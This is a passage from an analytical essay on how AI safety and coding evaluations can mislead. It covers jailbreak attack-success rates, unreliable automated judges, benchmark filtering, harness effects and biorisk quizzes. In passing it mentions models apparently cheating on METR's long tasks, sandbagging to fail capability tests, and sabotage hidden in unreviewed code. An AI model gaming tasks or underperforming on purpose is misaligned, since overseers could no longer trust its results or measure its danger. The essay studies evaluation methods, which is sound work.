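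Khan and Hadfield-Menell read the prompts on which the scorers disagreed most. Some were about how surveillance cameras or data breaches can reveal private information. One scorer would penalise any substantial explanation, while another would penalise only usable instructions. Scorers can more easily agree on whether an answer helps with fraud, so a developer that wants a result other people will accept has a reason to test for fraud first. Privacy was among the topics that Reuel and colleagues found in the fewest release reports.

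### Attack success rates

Red teams often report an attack success rate, which sounds like the share of their attacks that worked. In fact, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, researchers usually count the share of goals they achieved, and some allow themselves many attempts at each goal. If each attempt independently has a probability *p* of success, the probability of at least one success in *K* attempts is

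1 − (1 − p)^K.

In one published comparison, a method that was allowed 392 attempts per goal scored 89 per cent, while a rival with a single final attempt scored 31 per cent. A request that works 1 per cent of the time has a 98 per cent chance of working at least once in 392 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues liken comparing these scores to comparing two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one. Either rate can be useful by itself, since a determined criminal may try hundreds of times and an ordinary user won't.

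Rates can also differ because the scorer makes mistakes. If the true success rate is α, the reported rate will on average be

(share of real successes the scorer catches) × α + (share of failures it wrongly flags) × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two equally unsafe systems, each with a true attack success rate of 50 per cent. The scorer correctly classifies 80 per cent of the answers from both. On the first system, it detects 90 per cent of the successful attacks and wrongly flags 30 per cent of the failed ones, for a reported rate of 60 per cent. On the second, it detects 76 per cent and wrongly flags 16 per cent, for a reported rate of 46 per cent. Readers would conclude that the second system was safer, although the difference comes entirely from the scorer's errors. Using the same scorer for both systems doesn't prevent this, because its errors can differ between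 them, for instance if one model refuses in an unusual way.

The formula also implies that false alarms matter most when a model is fairly safe. Suppose a scorer catches 90 per cent of successes and wrongly flags only 5 per cent of failures. When the true rate is 50 per cent, the reported rate will be 47.5 per cent, which is close enough for most purposes, but when the true rate is 2 per cent, the reported rate will be 6.7 per cent, more than three times as high. If a developer then halved the true rate to 1 per cent, the reported rate would fall only to 5.9 per cent.

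### How far automated judges overcount

In *AdvPrefix*, Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) compared common automated judges with 800 human labels and found an overcount of about this size. On Gemma 2, the judges gave a success rate of nearly 40 per cent, when the true rate was 10 per cent. Even a judge that caught every real success would have to count about a third of the failures as successes to reach 40 per cent. Part of the gap comes from how success was defined, though, because Zhu and colleagues didn't count incomplete or off-topic answers as successes.

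*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reaches the harsher conclusion, based on 6,642 human labels, that four common automated judges did little better than chance at telling harmful answers from harmless ones. But the human labellers saw only answers that another automated judge had already flagged, so most of the easy cases, such as flat refusals, were missing. The judges would surely do better on a model's full output. The result is still worrying, because red teams count flagged answers as successes. In one comparison, the attack that had looked most effective became the least effective once the researchers corrected for false alarms.

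Combining several judges didn't help much. On some kinds of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were usually wrong. So agreement between scorers, including the agreement about fraud, doesn't prove that they are right.

Other judges undercount harmful answers. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares four judges with the majority view of human labellers on 596 answers. For every 100 harmful answers, a classifier built for this task would count about 117, while three small general-purpose language models would count about 80, 19 and 7. A company that used the last of these because it was cheap to run would greatly understate its risk.

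*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compares eight scorers on the same 1,040 answers from two older Meta models. A human annotator judged 4.2 per cent of Llama 2's answers harmful and 5.0 per cent of Llama 3's, a difference that could be due to chance. One scorer reported 4.4 and 1.9 per cent, which makes Llama 3 look safer. OpenAI's moderation tool reported 3.5 and 7.7 per cent, which makes Llama 3 look more dangerous. The tool had flagged many of Llama 3's refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. The human labels aren't a perfect standard either, because they all came from one of the researchers.

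Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only 5 developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. In 18 papers, the researchers left the definition to the scoring model. This is good evidence for Abraham Kaplan's law of the instrument, at least among academics, because researchers who use a ready-made scorer this way also adopt its definition of harm.

Superficial wording can mislead AI judges too. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) asked 11 AI judges whether an answer was safer with or without an apology added to the beginning. The correct response was that the two versions were equally safe, but one judge almost always chose the one with the apology. The effect was much smaller, at most 15 percentage points, when the judges compared answers from two different models. These judges are now old, and newer ones may be less easily misled.

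Some scorers are much better than others, however. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six on two sets of human-labelled answers. The best one breaks a harmful request into smaller questions and marks the answer to each. It matched the human labels on 92 per cent of answers in one set and 95 per cent in the other. Its creators also built the first set, which may have helped it on that set but not on the second. Scorers that gave a single overall verdict did worse, even with the same underlying AI model.

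*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) is a counterexample to the more discouraging results. Its researchers tested candidate judges against human labels before choosing two, which agreed closely on individual answers and ranked eight models in the same order. Large disagreements between scorers are therefore avoidable, at least for some kinds of behaviour, if researchers check the judges first.

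### How the scorer selects the questions

The easiest way for benchmark builders to deal with a hard-to-score question is to leave it out. StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench selected prompts with specific, checkable answers, and harms that a model can commit in a single piece of text. This made scoring more consistent. Khan and Hadfield-Menell report that when the scorer changed, results for these two sets varied with an average standard deviation of about 0.11, compared with 0.20 for HarmEval's prompts.

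But limiting tests to questions with checkable answers also excludes advice that is harmful only to a particular person, and persuasion that works only on a particular audience. Limiting them to single pieces of text excludes harm that builds up over a long conversation. The recipe company would keep its questions about ingredients but lose its tests for the forgotten allergy and the unhealthy diet, which together cause 70 of its 100 cases of harm.

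HarmEval used a different filter, keeping only prompts that scored at least 0.7 on Perspective, an older tool for detecting toxic comments. This convenient filter selects for nasty wording, so it would tend to reduce coverage by removing harmful requests that are politely worded, such as one for help with cheating a relative out of her savings. It didn't make scoring easier or more consistent either, since HarmEval's prompts produced the most disagreement of all.

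Another benchmark, GuidedBench, includes only direct, answerable requests that current models refuse when asked plainly. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) explains that this makes judging more reliable. The rule also suits the study of attacks, since an attack is an attempt to get around a refusal. But it excludes every harmful request that the models already grant, and any user could cause those failures without an attack. A low score on the remaining requests would provide little evidence about how often those failures occur.

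*A Coin Flip for Safety* ranked 100 harmful behaviours by how accurately AI judges scored them and put the 41 they scored most accurately into a new benchmark called ReliableBench. This raised the judges' average accuracy to 70 per cent. The other 59 behaviours are the ones judges misread most, and nothing suggests they are less dangerous. The paper warns that current evaluations may be biased towards harms that are easy to classify and may overlook subtler ones. It also provides a separate collection of the hardest answers for testing judges, but a developer could run ReliableBench alone.

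Data from Wan and colleagues illustrate how much this kind of filtering can hide. All eight of their scorers agreed on 928 of the 1,040 answers. The human annotator found 48 harmful answers, and 39 of those were among the 112 on which the scorers disagreed. If Wan and colleagues had dropped the disputed answers as too unreliable to use, the share the annotator judged harmful would have fallen from 4.6 per cent to 1.0 per cent, and the models would have looked almost five times safer.

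Careless selection of prompts can also make models look worse. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts and found that it included a request for tips on using adult dating apps, which the rules don't forbid under any reasonable reading. They judged that only one of the ten prompts about political activities clearly asked for something OpenAI's policy forbids, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. Earlier researchers had used this political category to report a success rate above 80 per cent against OpenAI's models, and had presented this as the models breaking OpenAI's own rules.

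### The same questions with and without answer options

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested how much the multiple-choice format, which is easy to score, affects safety results. The experiment ran five models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, on 220 questions, each in both a multiple-choice and an open-ended version.

| What the questions test | Score with options | Score without options |
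|---|---|---|
| Avoiding social bias | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| Not just agreeing with the user | 33.7% | 53.3% |
| General knowledge | 85.4% | 76.2% |

The format also changed which model came first. On the questions about agreeing with the user, GPT-5.2 led when the models chose from listed answers (57 per cent to Claude's 42), and Claude led when they wrote their own (75 per cent to 60). Gringras scored the multiple-choice answers with a program and the open-ended ones with an AI judge, so the gaps between formats combine the effect of the format with the effect of the scorer. They also can't show which score is closer to how the models behave in ordinary use.

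The models looked worse in the convenient format on all three safety topics, so convenient tests don't always make a model look better. The models did look better in that format on general knowledge, but the same bias in a test of dangerous knowledge, where a higher score means more risk, would again make the risk look larger. Gringras didn't test dangerous knowledge, and it may not follow this pattern.

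In a larger experiment with 60,112 scored answers, Gringras tested six models in three kinds of scaffold, which is software that organises a model's work. Two kinds changed the average safety score by less than one percentage point. The third, which splits a question into parts and combines the answers, lowered it by 7.3 points. Much of this apparent loss of safety probably came from damage to the test, because the software usually lost the answer options when it split multiple-choice questions. When Gringras put the options back on a sample of questions, four of five models recovered between 40 and 91 per cent of what they had lost, and the fifth recovered nothing.

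One set of questions tested whether models refuse dangerous requests without refusing harmless ones, and an AI judge marked the answers. Gringras also tried a cheaper method, a program that searches for words typical of refusals. Relying on that program would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of the five findings that Gringras checked.

Across the whole experiment, the choice of benchmark explained 15.1 per cent of the variation in results and the choice of scaffold 0.5 per cent. Gringras built the testing software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models he tested, but when he left that model out, the 7.3-point drop shrank only to 5.6 points.

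### Safety scores that follow general ability

A benchmark can also measure something other than safety even when its scorer works as intended. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) suspected in *Safetywashing* that many safety benchmarks mostly measure how capable a model is. If so, a company could train a bigger model and advertise its higher safety score as progress on safety.

To test this, they collected the scores of 26 chat models on ability tests in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put all the tests on the same scale, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of scores that best captured the differences between models. This sum accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation, so they treated it as a general capability score. For each safety benchmark, they then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on that benchmark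 and their ranking by capability.

The correlation was 78.7 per cent for MT-Bench, in which an AI judge marks conversations, and 62.1 per cent for Chatbot Arena, in which people vote for the better of two answers. Researchers used both benchmarks to measure alignment with human preferences, but these correlations were similar to those among ordinary ability tests, which averaged 67.5 per cent. Ren and colleagues counted correlations below 40 per cent as low.

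One objection is that few people would now call either of these a safety test, since users naturally prefer answers from a more capable model. A better objection is that a safety score can correlate with capability and still be accurate. A more capable recipe assistant may suggest fewer poisonous recipes, and Ren and colleagues accept that capable systems cause fewer random accidents. Their complaint still holds against a company that claims credit for safety work it didn't do. They also correctly warn that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, since random numbers would have a low correlation too.

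Later tests found that how closely safety scores track general knowledge depends on the scoring formula. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, studied a benchmark in which models read records of AI agents at work and decide whether each one is unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. Across 20 models, F1 had a correlation of 0.76 with a test of general knowledge. When the same answers were scored by the share of safe records correctly recognised as safe, the correlation was only 0.16.

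F1 has another flaw here. If a share *π* of the records is unsafe, a program that always says "unsafe" will get

F1 = 2π ÷ (1 + π).

In this benchmark π is 0.527, so the program would score 0.690 without reading any of the records. That is higher than the scores of 5 of the 21 real models, all of which can tell safe from unsafe records to some extent.

Another benchmark in the same study measures how much of a harmful task an AI agent completes, so an agent that tries to do harm and fails gets a good safety score, just as one that refuses does. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, got the best score, though it recognised only 4 per cent of the safe records as safe. Its score may reflect incompetence rather than restraint. If so, greater capability would lower a model's safety score on this benchmark, the opposite of what Ren and colleagues found.

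*Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) reports a similar split for eight agents that operate phones. General capability had a correlation of 0.906 with one safety measure and 0.239 with another. Eight agents is a very small sample for estimating correlations. With seven models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety benchmarks, which looked like a strong trade-off, but it disappeared when they had 18 models. So there is probably no general answer to whether safety benchmarks measure capability. Researchers would have to check each benchmark with each scoring formula on many models.

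### Convenient scorers and flattering ones

Most of these experiments used small open models, many of them now old. One reason, according to *A Coin Flip for Safety*, is that companies often suspend the accounts of researchers who submit harmful requests, and they also change or withdraw models without notice. Abraham Kaplan's remark therefore also applies to people who study scorers. Gringras tested larger commercial models and still found big effects, but on bias and truthfulness rather than on weapons or cyberattacks.

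*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) also included larger models and reported scoring costs. It tested whether models admit in their written reasoning that a hint influenced their answer. A program that searches for phrases such as "the professor suggested" costs nothing to run, and it found an admission in 74.4 per cent of 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4, which was asked to check whether the model treated the hint as a reason, found one in 69.7 per cent and cost $48.99. The overall rates are close, but for hints that relied on the model's tendency to please, the program found admissions in 96.8 per cent of cases and Claude in 53.9 per cent.

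At that price, a large company can afford to try a second scorer, but the second result wouldn't necessarily be accurate. Young doesn't claim that either method is correct, and finding out would require good human labels or evidence of actual harm. The experiments also don't show why companies choose the scorers they do. A developer could run five scorers on the ForbiddenQuestions answers and publish the 12 per cent result, or it could publish a much higher figure because the scorer that produced it was already installed.

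Outsiders could tell whether developers choose scorers that flatter their models or use whatever they have at hand if companies released their models' saved answers and listed the scorers they had tried. Researchers could then rescore the answers with several other scorers. The published figures should look better than the alternatives nearly every time if developers choose flattering scorers, but sometimes better and sometimes worse if they use whatever they have at hand.

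## Software ability measured by automatic tests and by other means

Programming is one of the easiest skills to score automatically, because a computer can run a program and check the output. Researchers have also measured it more slowly, by asking experienced programmers to review AI-written code and by following developers at work for months. If the quick and slow measurements disagree even for programming, there is less reason to trust quick measurements of harms that are harder to score.

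Coding scores also matter for safety, because a model that writes good software could speed up AI research. OpenAI tracks this risk as "self-improvement", and its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes monitoring progress in software engineering as an important part of the company's risk policy.

### How tests mark a solution

SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench that OpenAI published in August 2024, contains 500 tasks, each based on a problem, or issue, that a user had reported. The model reads the issue and the project's code, then writes a patch that changes the code. A program then runs tests that come from the human programmer's original solution. The task counts as solved only if the patch passes every test.

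METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, gives a typical example in its *Research Update* (2025). The task was to write a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting symbols that readers see as one, such as a family emoji that the computer stores as several characters. The human programmer had written 26 test cases, one of which checks that the first three characters of "hello" come out as "hel".

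Unlike the human's version, the AI's version first checked that it had received a text and two whole numbers. Every test supplies inputs of these types, so the tests can't show whether the checks are useful or just clutter. The tests also don't cover the documentation or whether the next programmer will understand the code.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI warns that programmers write them to check one particular change, so a correct solution that works differently may fail. A coding score can therefore be too high or too low, and finding out which requires some other measurement.

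### Solutions that pass the tests but fail review

For its first comparison, METR took 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken human programmers between 20 minutes and four hours, and 1.3 hours on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, attempted them without seeing the automatic tests and passed 38 per cent of the time, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR then reviewed 15 of the solutions by hand and judged that none was ready to use.

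Only four of those 15 had passed the tests. One of the four still had a fault in its main function, all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. Inadequate tests and poor documentation were about as common among the solutions that failed, so in this small sample, passing indicated little beyond whether the code worked.

METR estimated that repairing a solution that had passed would take 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time the original work had taken, so the code could still be useful even though none of it was ready to use. However, METR's own staff made these judgements, and four solutions is a very small sample. Even if half of all passing solutions were usable, a random four would include no usable ones about 6 per cent of the time.

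A larger comparison by METR (2026) fixed several of these problems. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into an open-source project, reviewed 296 AI-written patches from SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from five models and covered 95 tasks in three projects. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before, and accepted only 68 per cent of them. METR didn't tell the maintainers which patches were AI-written.

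METR used this figure to adjust for the maintainers' strictness. If the maintainers accepted 34 per cent of a model's patches, METR would count that as 34 ÷ 68, or 50 per cent. The models' adjusted scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than their scores on the automatic tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. Even with the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests.

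The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good AI patches as often as good human ones and never accept a bad patch. If they sometimes accept bad ones, the true share of good AI patches is lower than the adjusted figure. METR also checked whether the tests had failed valid patches. Maintainers reviewed some patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid solution to only one of those issues. Overly strict tests therefore seem to have been a minor problem in this sample.

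The maintainers rejected patches for three main reasons: the patch didn't solve the problem, it broke other parts of the program, or its code was poorly written, for instance because it was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the test score rose a good deal, but maintainers also found more patches that passed the tests without properly fixing the issue. From Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the improvement was mostly in code quality.

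METR also converted both sets of scores into time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a human would need to complete a task at which the model succeeds half the time.

| Model | Time horizon by automatic tests | Time horizon by maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
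| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

These estimates are rough, because most SWE-bench tasks take humans a similar length of time and METR had to extrapolate beyond them. But a sixfold difference for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is too large to ignore. The METR time horizons that forecasters often cite come from other tasks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that those tasks are all scored automatically too, and METR lists automatic scoring among five systematic differences between its tasks and real ones.

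The comparison also put the models at a disadvantage, because each had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer usually gets comments from a maintainer and tries again. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults, and it doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code.

### More code and slightly more software

Developers at work can correct an AI's code before anyone else sees it, so studies of their output avoid the single-attempt problem. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests (code changes submitted for approval) per developer within a year.

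The company reached the goal in ten months. Developers made an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with coworkers' output in the same month. They attributed an increase of about 1.5 times to the developer's own use of AI. The rest of the increase happened for all developers at the same time, so it may or may not have been due to AI.

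The company's typical pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, even though a public target encourages people to split their work into smaller pieces. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier one fell slightly. An increase would have been a sign of bad code.

However, the company was also checking its code less carefully. The share of pull requests that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The company still merged 85 per cent of pull requests, far more than METR's maintainers would have accepted, but a high acceptance rate is weaker evidence of quality when reviewers approve changes without comment. Reversals reflect only the faults that somebody notices and thinks worth undoing. He and colleagues conclude that quality didn't drop suddenly, but say they can't rule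 out a slower decline.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied developers' output from lines of code through to finished releases. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, and matched each new user of an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. The tools were autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

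| Output | Level after adopting AI tools (1 = before) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

A company that counted lines of code would think its developers had become 17 times as productive, while one that counted releases would see a gain of 30 per cent. The release figure leaves out agents that work alone, because they can't release software themselves. Without those agents, commits rose by about 140 per cent instead of 180, and the lower figure is the fairer one to compare with the rise in releases.

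Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by bottlenecks. Someone still has to review the code, decide what to build and launch the product. In their model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, and the two are poor substitutes for each other. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where 0 would mean that extra code is useless without extra effort. If code and effort both start at 1 and count equally, this gives

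output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3).

Doubling the code while effort stays the same raises output by 21 per cent, and even unlimited code would raise it by only 26 per cent.

Bottlenecks may not be the whole explanation, because a developer who writes twice as many features can put them all in the same monthly release, and a count of releases would miss the difference. Demirer and colleagues therefore also examined four app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps in the apps' first three months did not. The extra apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet.

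The two studies' main results differ partly because they measure different stages of software production. He and colleagues counted pull requests, which are in the middle of the chain, and found that output doubled without an obvious loss of quality. Demirer and colleagues found an even larger rise at that stage, but only a small gain in finished software. Suppose the recipe company's programmers double their pull requests while its dietitian still approves one new version a month. Reversals may stay rare, but the number of releases won't change. The studies also cover different people, since He and colleagues studied paid staff at one company that was keen on AI, and Demirer and colleagues mostly observed public projects.

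### The test setup as part of the instrument

A model's score also depends on the software that connects it to the test. The clearest recent case comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules and goals an AI has to work out by playing. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test programming, but like writing software, it requires an agent to remember what it has tried over many steps. The score compares how many moves the AI and humans need.

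In July 2026 OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI attributes much of this low score to the standard setup, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages when the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised older messages instead, as it does in its own products, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

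Later models showed similar gaps. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, gives both scores for the model OpenAI released in September. ARC Prize lists a November score of 100 per cent for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, but Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that this required a special setup. With the standard setup, the model scored 70.3 per cent, according to an ARC Prize figure that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted on his blog that month.

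| Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

GPT-6 Astra's best run cost about $19,000 with the adapted setup and $26,000 without it. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the model scored 96.7 per cent in the adapted setup with its reasoning turned off, well above its best standard score.

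OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9 per cent score and says that the model "saturates" the benchmark. Many people, including The Next Web by its own admission, compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although only the older model's score came from the standard setup. On that setup, the improvement was still very large, from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent.

The right setup depends on the purpose of the test. ARC Prize uses a plain setup to compare models fairly, and a company that sells a model has an interest in using a setup that makes it score higher. But a test of how dangerous a model could be should use the best setup available, because a capable user would. A developer that ran only the plain setup would have understated GPT-6 Astra's ability by 37 points.

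Coding benchmark scores also depend on the testing setup. Scores improved significantly when the research group Epoch AI upgraded its setup in February 2026, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*. METR's comparison of test scores with maintainers' scores used solutions from before that upgrade. Better software might have produced better patches, though METR guessed that it would raise both scores about equally.

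### From coding scores to the speed of AI research

A high coding score would overstate the danger of faster AI research if writing code were only a small part of the work. In a ten-week research project, for example, programming might take four weeks, and choosing ideas, waiting for experiments and interpreting results the other six. If AI made the programming ten times as fast, the project would take 6.4 weeks, a speedup of about 1.6 times. If people also had to spend a third of the original programming time repairing the code, as METR estimated in 2025, the speedup would fall to 1.3 times. Even if AI wrote perfect code instantly, the project would go only about 1.7 times as fast, less than the doubling in Anthropic's risk threshold.

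If AI also halved the remaining six weeks of other work, the project would take 3.4 weeks and research would go almost three times as fast. A coding test wouldn't predict this, because it doesn't measure whether a model can choose good ideas or interpret an experiment. Models with the same score could therefore produce a modest speed-up or a very large one.

Coding tests can also understate the danger more directly, through a weak setup, as with ARC-AGI-3, or a saturated benchmark. The maintainers' standards may be too strict for measuring danger. METR's 2025 projects were large and mature, with hundreds of contributors, and documentation and tidy code matter a great deal in such projects. A researcher who writes a program for one experiment and deletes it the next day may need only code that works. For that kind of work, the automatic test could be more accurate than the maintainer's verdict.

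AI can also remove bottlenecks. In Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer suggests finding where people spend too much time and using AI there. The company that He and colleagues studied did this with code review. An AI developer in a hurry could do the same, and its research would speed up more than one would expect from the figures on releases.

Some developers seem to be moving that way. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the public code of 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. A human other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests with no trace of AI use. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with such traces, but the gap vanished when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. The rate fell below 30 per cent for a group the paper calls fleet operators, which showed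 the strongest signs of automation. That group's rate was only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before these tools were in use, so AI can't explain all of the difference.

When nobody reviews code, faults or deliberate sabotage in it are more likely to go unnoticed. Coding scores don't measure this second danger, so a company could correctly report that its model passes 90 per cent of coding tests without knowing how much of its own software anyone has read.

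In METR's comparisons, the automatic tests made the models look more useful than they were, and therefore more able to speed up research. A developer that relied on those scores alone would probably have overstated this particular risk. This counts against the argument, based on Abraham Kaplan's law, that developers play down danger.

### Whether the gap has narrowed

The newest model in METR's comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025, so the eight-minute time horizon is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The comparison doesn't show a clear trend either. Across all five models, the maintainers' scores rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than the test scores. When METR included only models that were the best at their release, the difference shrank to 4 points, with a standard error of 12.

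There is some indirect evidence from later models. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI wrote about 90 per cent of pull requests by the spring of 2026, and reviewers merged them as often as other pull requests. If half of the AI-written pull requests were still unusable, that merge rate would be hard to explain, even allowing for the developers' corrections and the more lenient review.

Newer models have also led to disagreement about whether a model has done a task at all, which is a more basic question than whether a maintainer would like the code. In June 2026 METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on METR's own tasks. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that the estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted apparent cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counted it as success. METR considers its test unreliable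 at the higher figure.

METR could settle much of this by repeating its review with current models and letting them revise their work after comments. It would need new issues, because OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, saying the benchmark was increasingly contaminated. OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which also grades solutions by running tests.

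## Biological and cyber risk measured by quick tests and by costly trials

OpenAI's safety policy sets thresholds for both biological weapons and cyberattacks, but existing tests suit cyberattacks much better. A program can check whether a model has broken into a computer, but not whether the model would help a beginner grow a virus. To assess the biological risk, companies therefore either ask the model questions about biology, which is quick, or watch people work in a laboratory, which takes months.

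### What biology questions can test

Ho and Berg (2025) examined biological risk testing at eight AI companies in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for Epoch AI. Questions that a program can mark made up about 40 per cent of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50 per cent of OpenAI's and 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Four of the eight (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had apparently published nothing about whether they tested for biological risk.

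Three public benchmarks were the most common. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, consists of questions about troubleshooting complicated virology experiments. SecureBio tried to write questions that nobody could answer by searching the internet, and expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialities. LAB-Bench tests whether a model would make a good research assistant, for instance by having it find an error that the testers inserted into a published protocol. WMDP consists of textbook-style multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge.

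Only the first of these was built to measure practical skill with dangerous viruses. LAB-Bench was meant to measure useful research skills, and Ho and Berg suggest that WMDP was designed for work on making models forget hazardous information. Companies that use these two benchmarks to estimate the risk of biological weapons are doing roughly what Abraham Kaplan described, and the benchmarks are sometimes poorly suited to that purpose. Ho and Berg point out that somebody planning an attack could look up the correct version of a public protocol, so it is unclear why spotting errors inserted into one would matter.

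Models also improved quickly on the public biology benchmarks. In early 2023 they mostly scored below human experts, but by June 2025 they were close to the maximum on most of the benchmarks. Scores on the Virology Capabilities Test were further from the maximum, but OpenAI's o3 had still outperformed 94 per cent of virologists on questions in their own specialities, according to a post published by METR (2026) and written by one of the organisers of a later laboratory trial.

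Written questions can't test physical skills that people learn by doing, such as keeping a sample sterile. They also don't account for the need for a laboratory, which is expensive and hard to set up secretly. Both omissions would make a high-scoring model look more dangerous than it is. Ho and Berg think sceptics somewhat exaggerate the importance of physical skill, since virologists don't rank it far above other obstacles and many people already have access to a laboratory. Written questions could also miss some danger, because a question with one right answer can't measure how much a model helps somebody who uses it every day for two months.

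### Why Claude Opus 4 got stronger safeguards

A model that could guide a beginner through making a biological weapon would almost certainly know enough to pass a biology quiz, so a low score is good evidence that a model can't do this. A high score is weaker evidence that it can, because knowledge is only part of what the beginner needs.

Suppose a company thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its new model could give a novice serious help. A model with that ability would pass the quiz 95 per cent of the time, and a model without it would pass 60 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance falls to 3 per cent if the model fails and rises only to 28 per cent if it passes. If the quiz were so easy that models without the ability also passed 95 per cent of the time, either result would leave the chance at 20 per cent.

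(The low score is reassuring only if the testers got the model to do its best. A model that was sandbagging, or that had a setup as unhelpful as the standard one for ARC-AGI-3, could fail the quiz and still be dangerous.)

Anthropic faced this problem in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. Its policy required protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain biological, chemical or nuclear weapons and use them. An earlier model, Claude 3 Opus, had stayed below even Anthropic's most cautious biological thresholds. Claude Opus 4 had greater knowledge, and Anthropic decided that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". It applied the protections as a precaution, without concluding that the model had crossed the threshold.

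Ho and Berg considered this largely justified, although they found no strong evidence that any model of the time could enable an amateur to make a biological weapon. They also had trouble interpreting Anthropic's more elaborate tests. One measured how much the model improved people's written plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Anthropic reported a score of 25 per cent without the model and set the threshold for significant additional risk at five times that, or 125 per cent. It didn't publish the marking scheme, so readers couldn't tell whether any model could reach the threshold, since scores might have been capped at 100 per cent.

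Anthropic still published more than its competitors, with ten biological evaluations for Claude Opus 4 compared with four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic's caution also shows a weakness of any rule that depends on test results. A company that runs no biological tests never gets a worrying score, so it never has to explain why it can't rule out the danger.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

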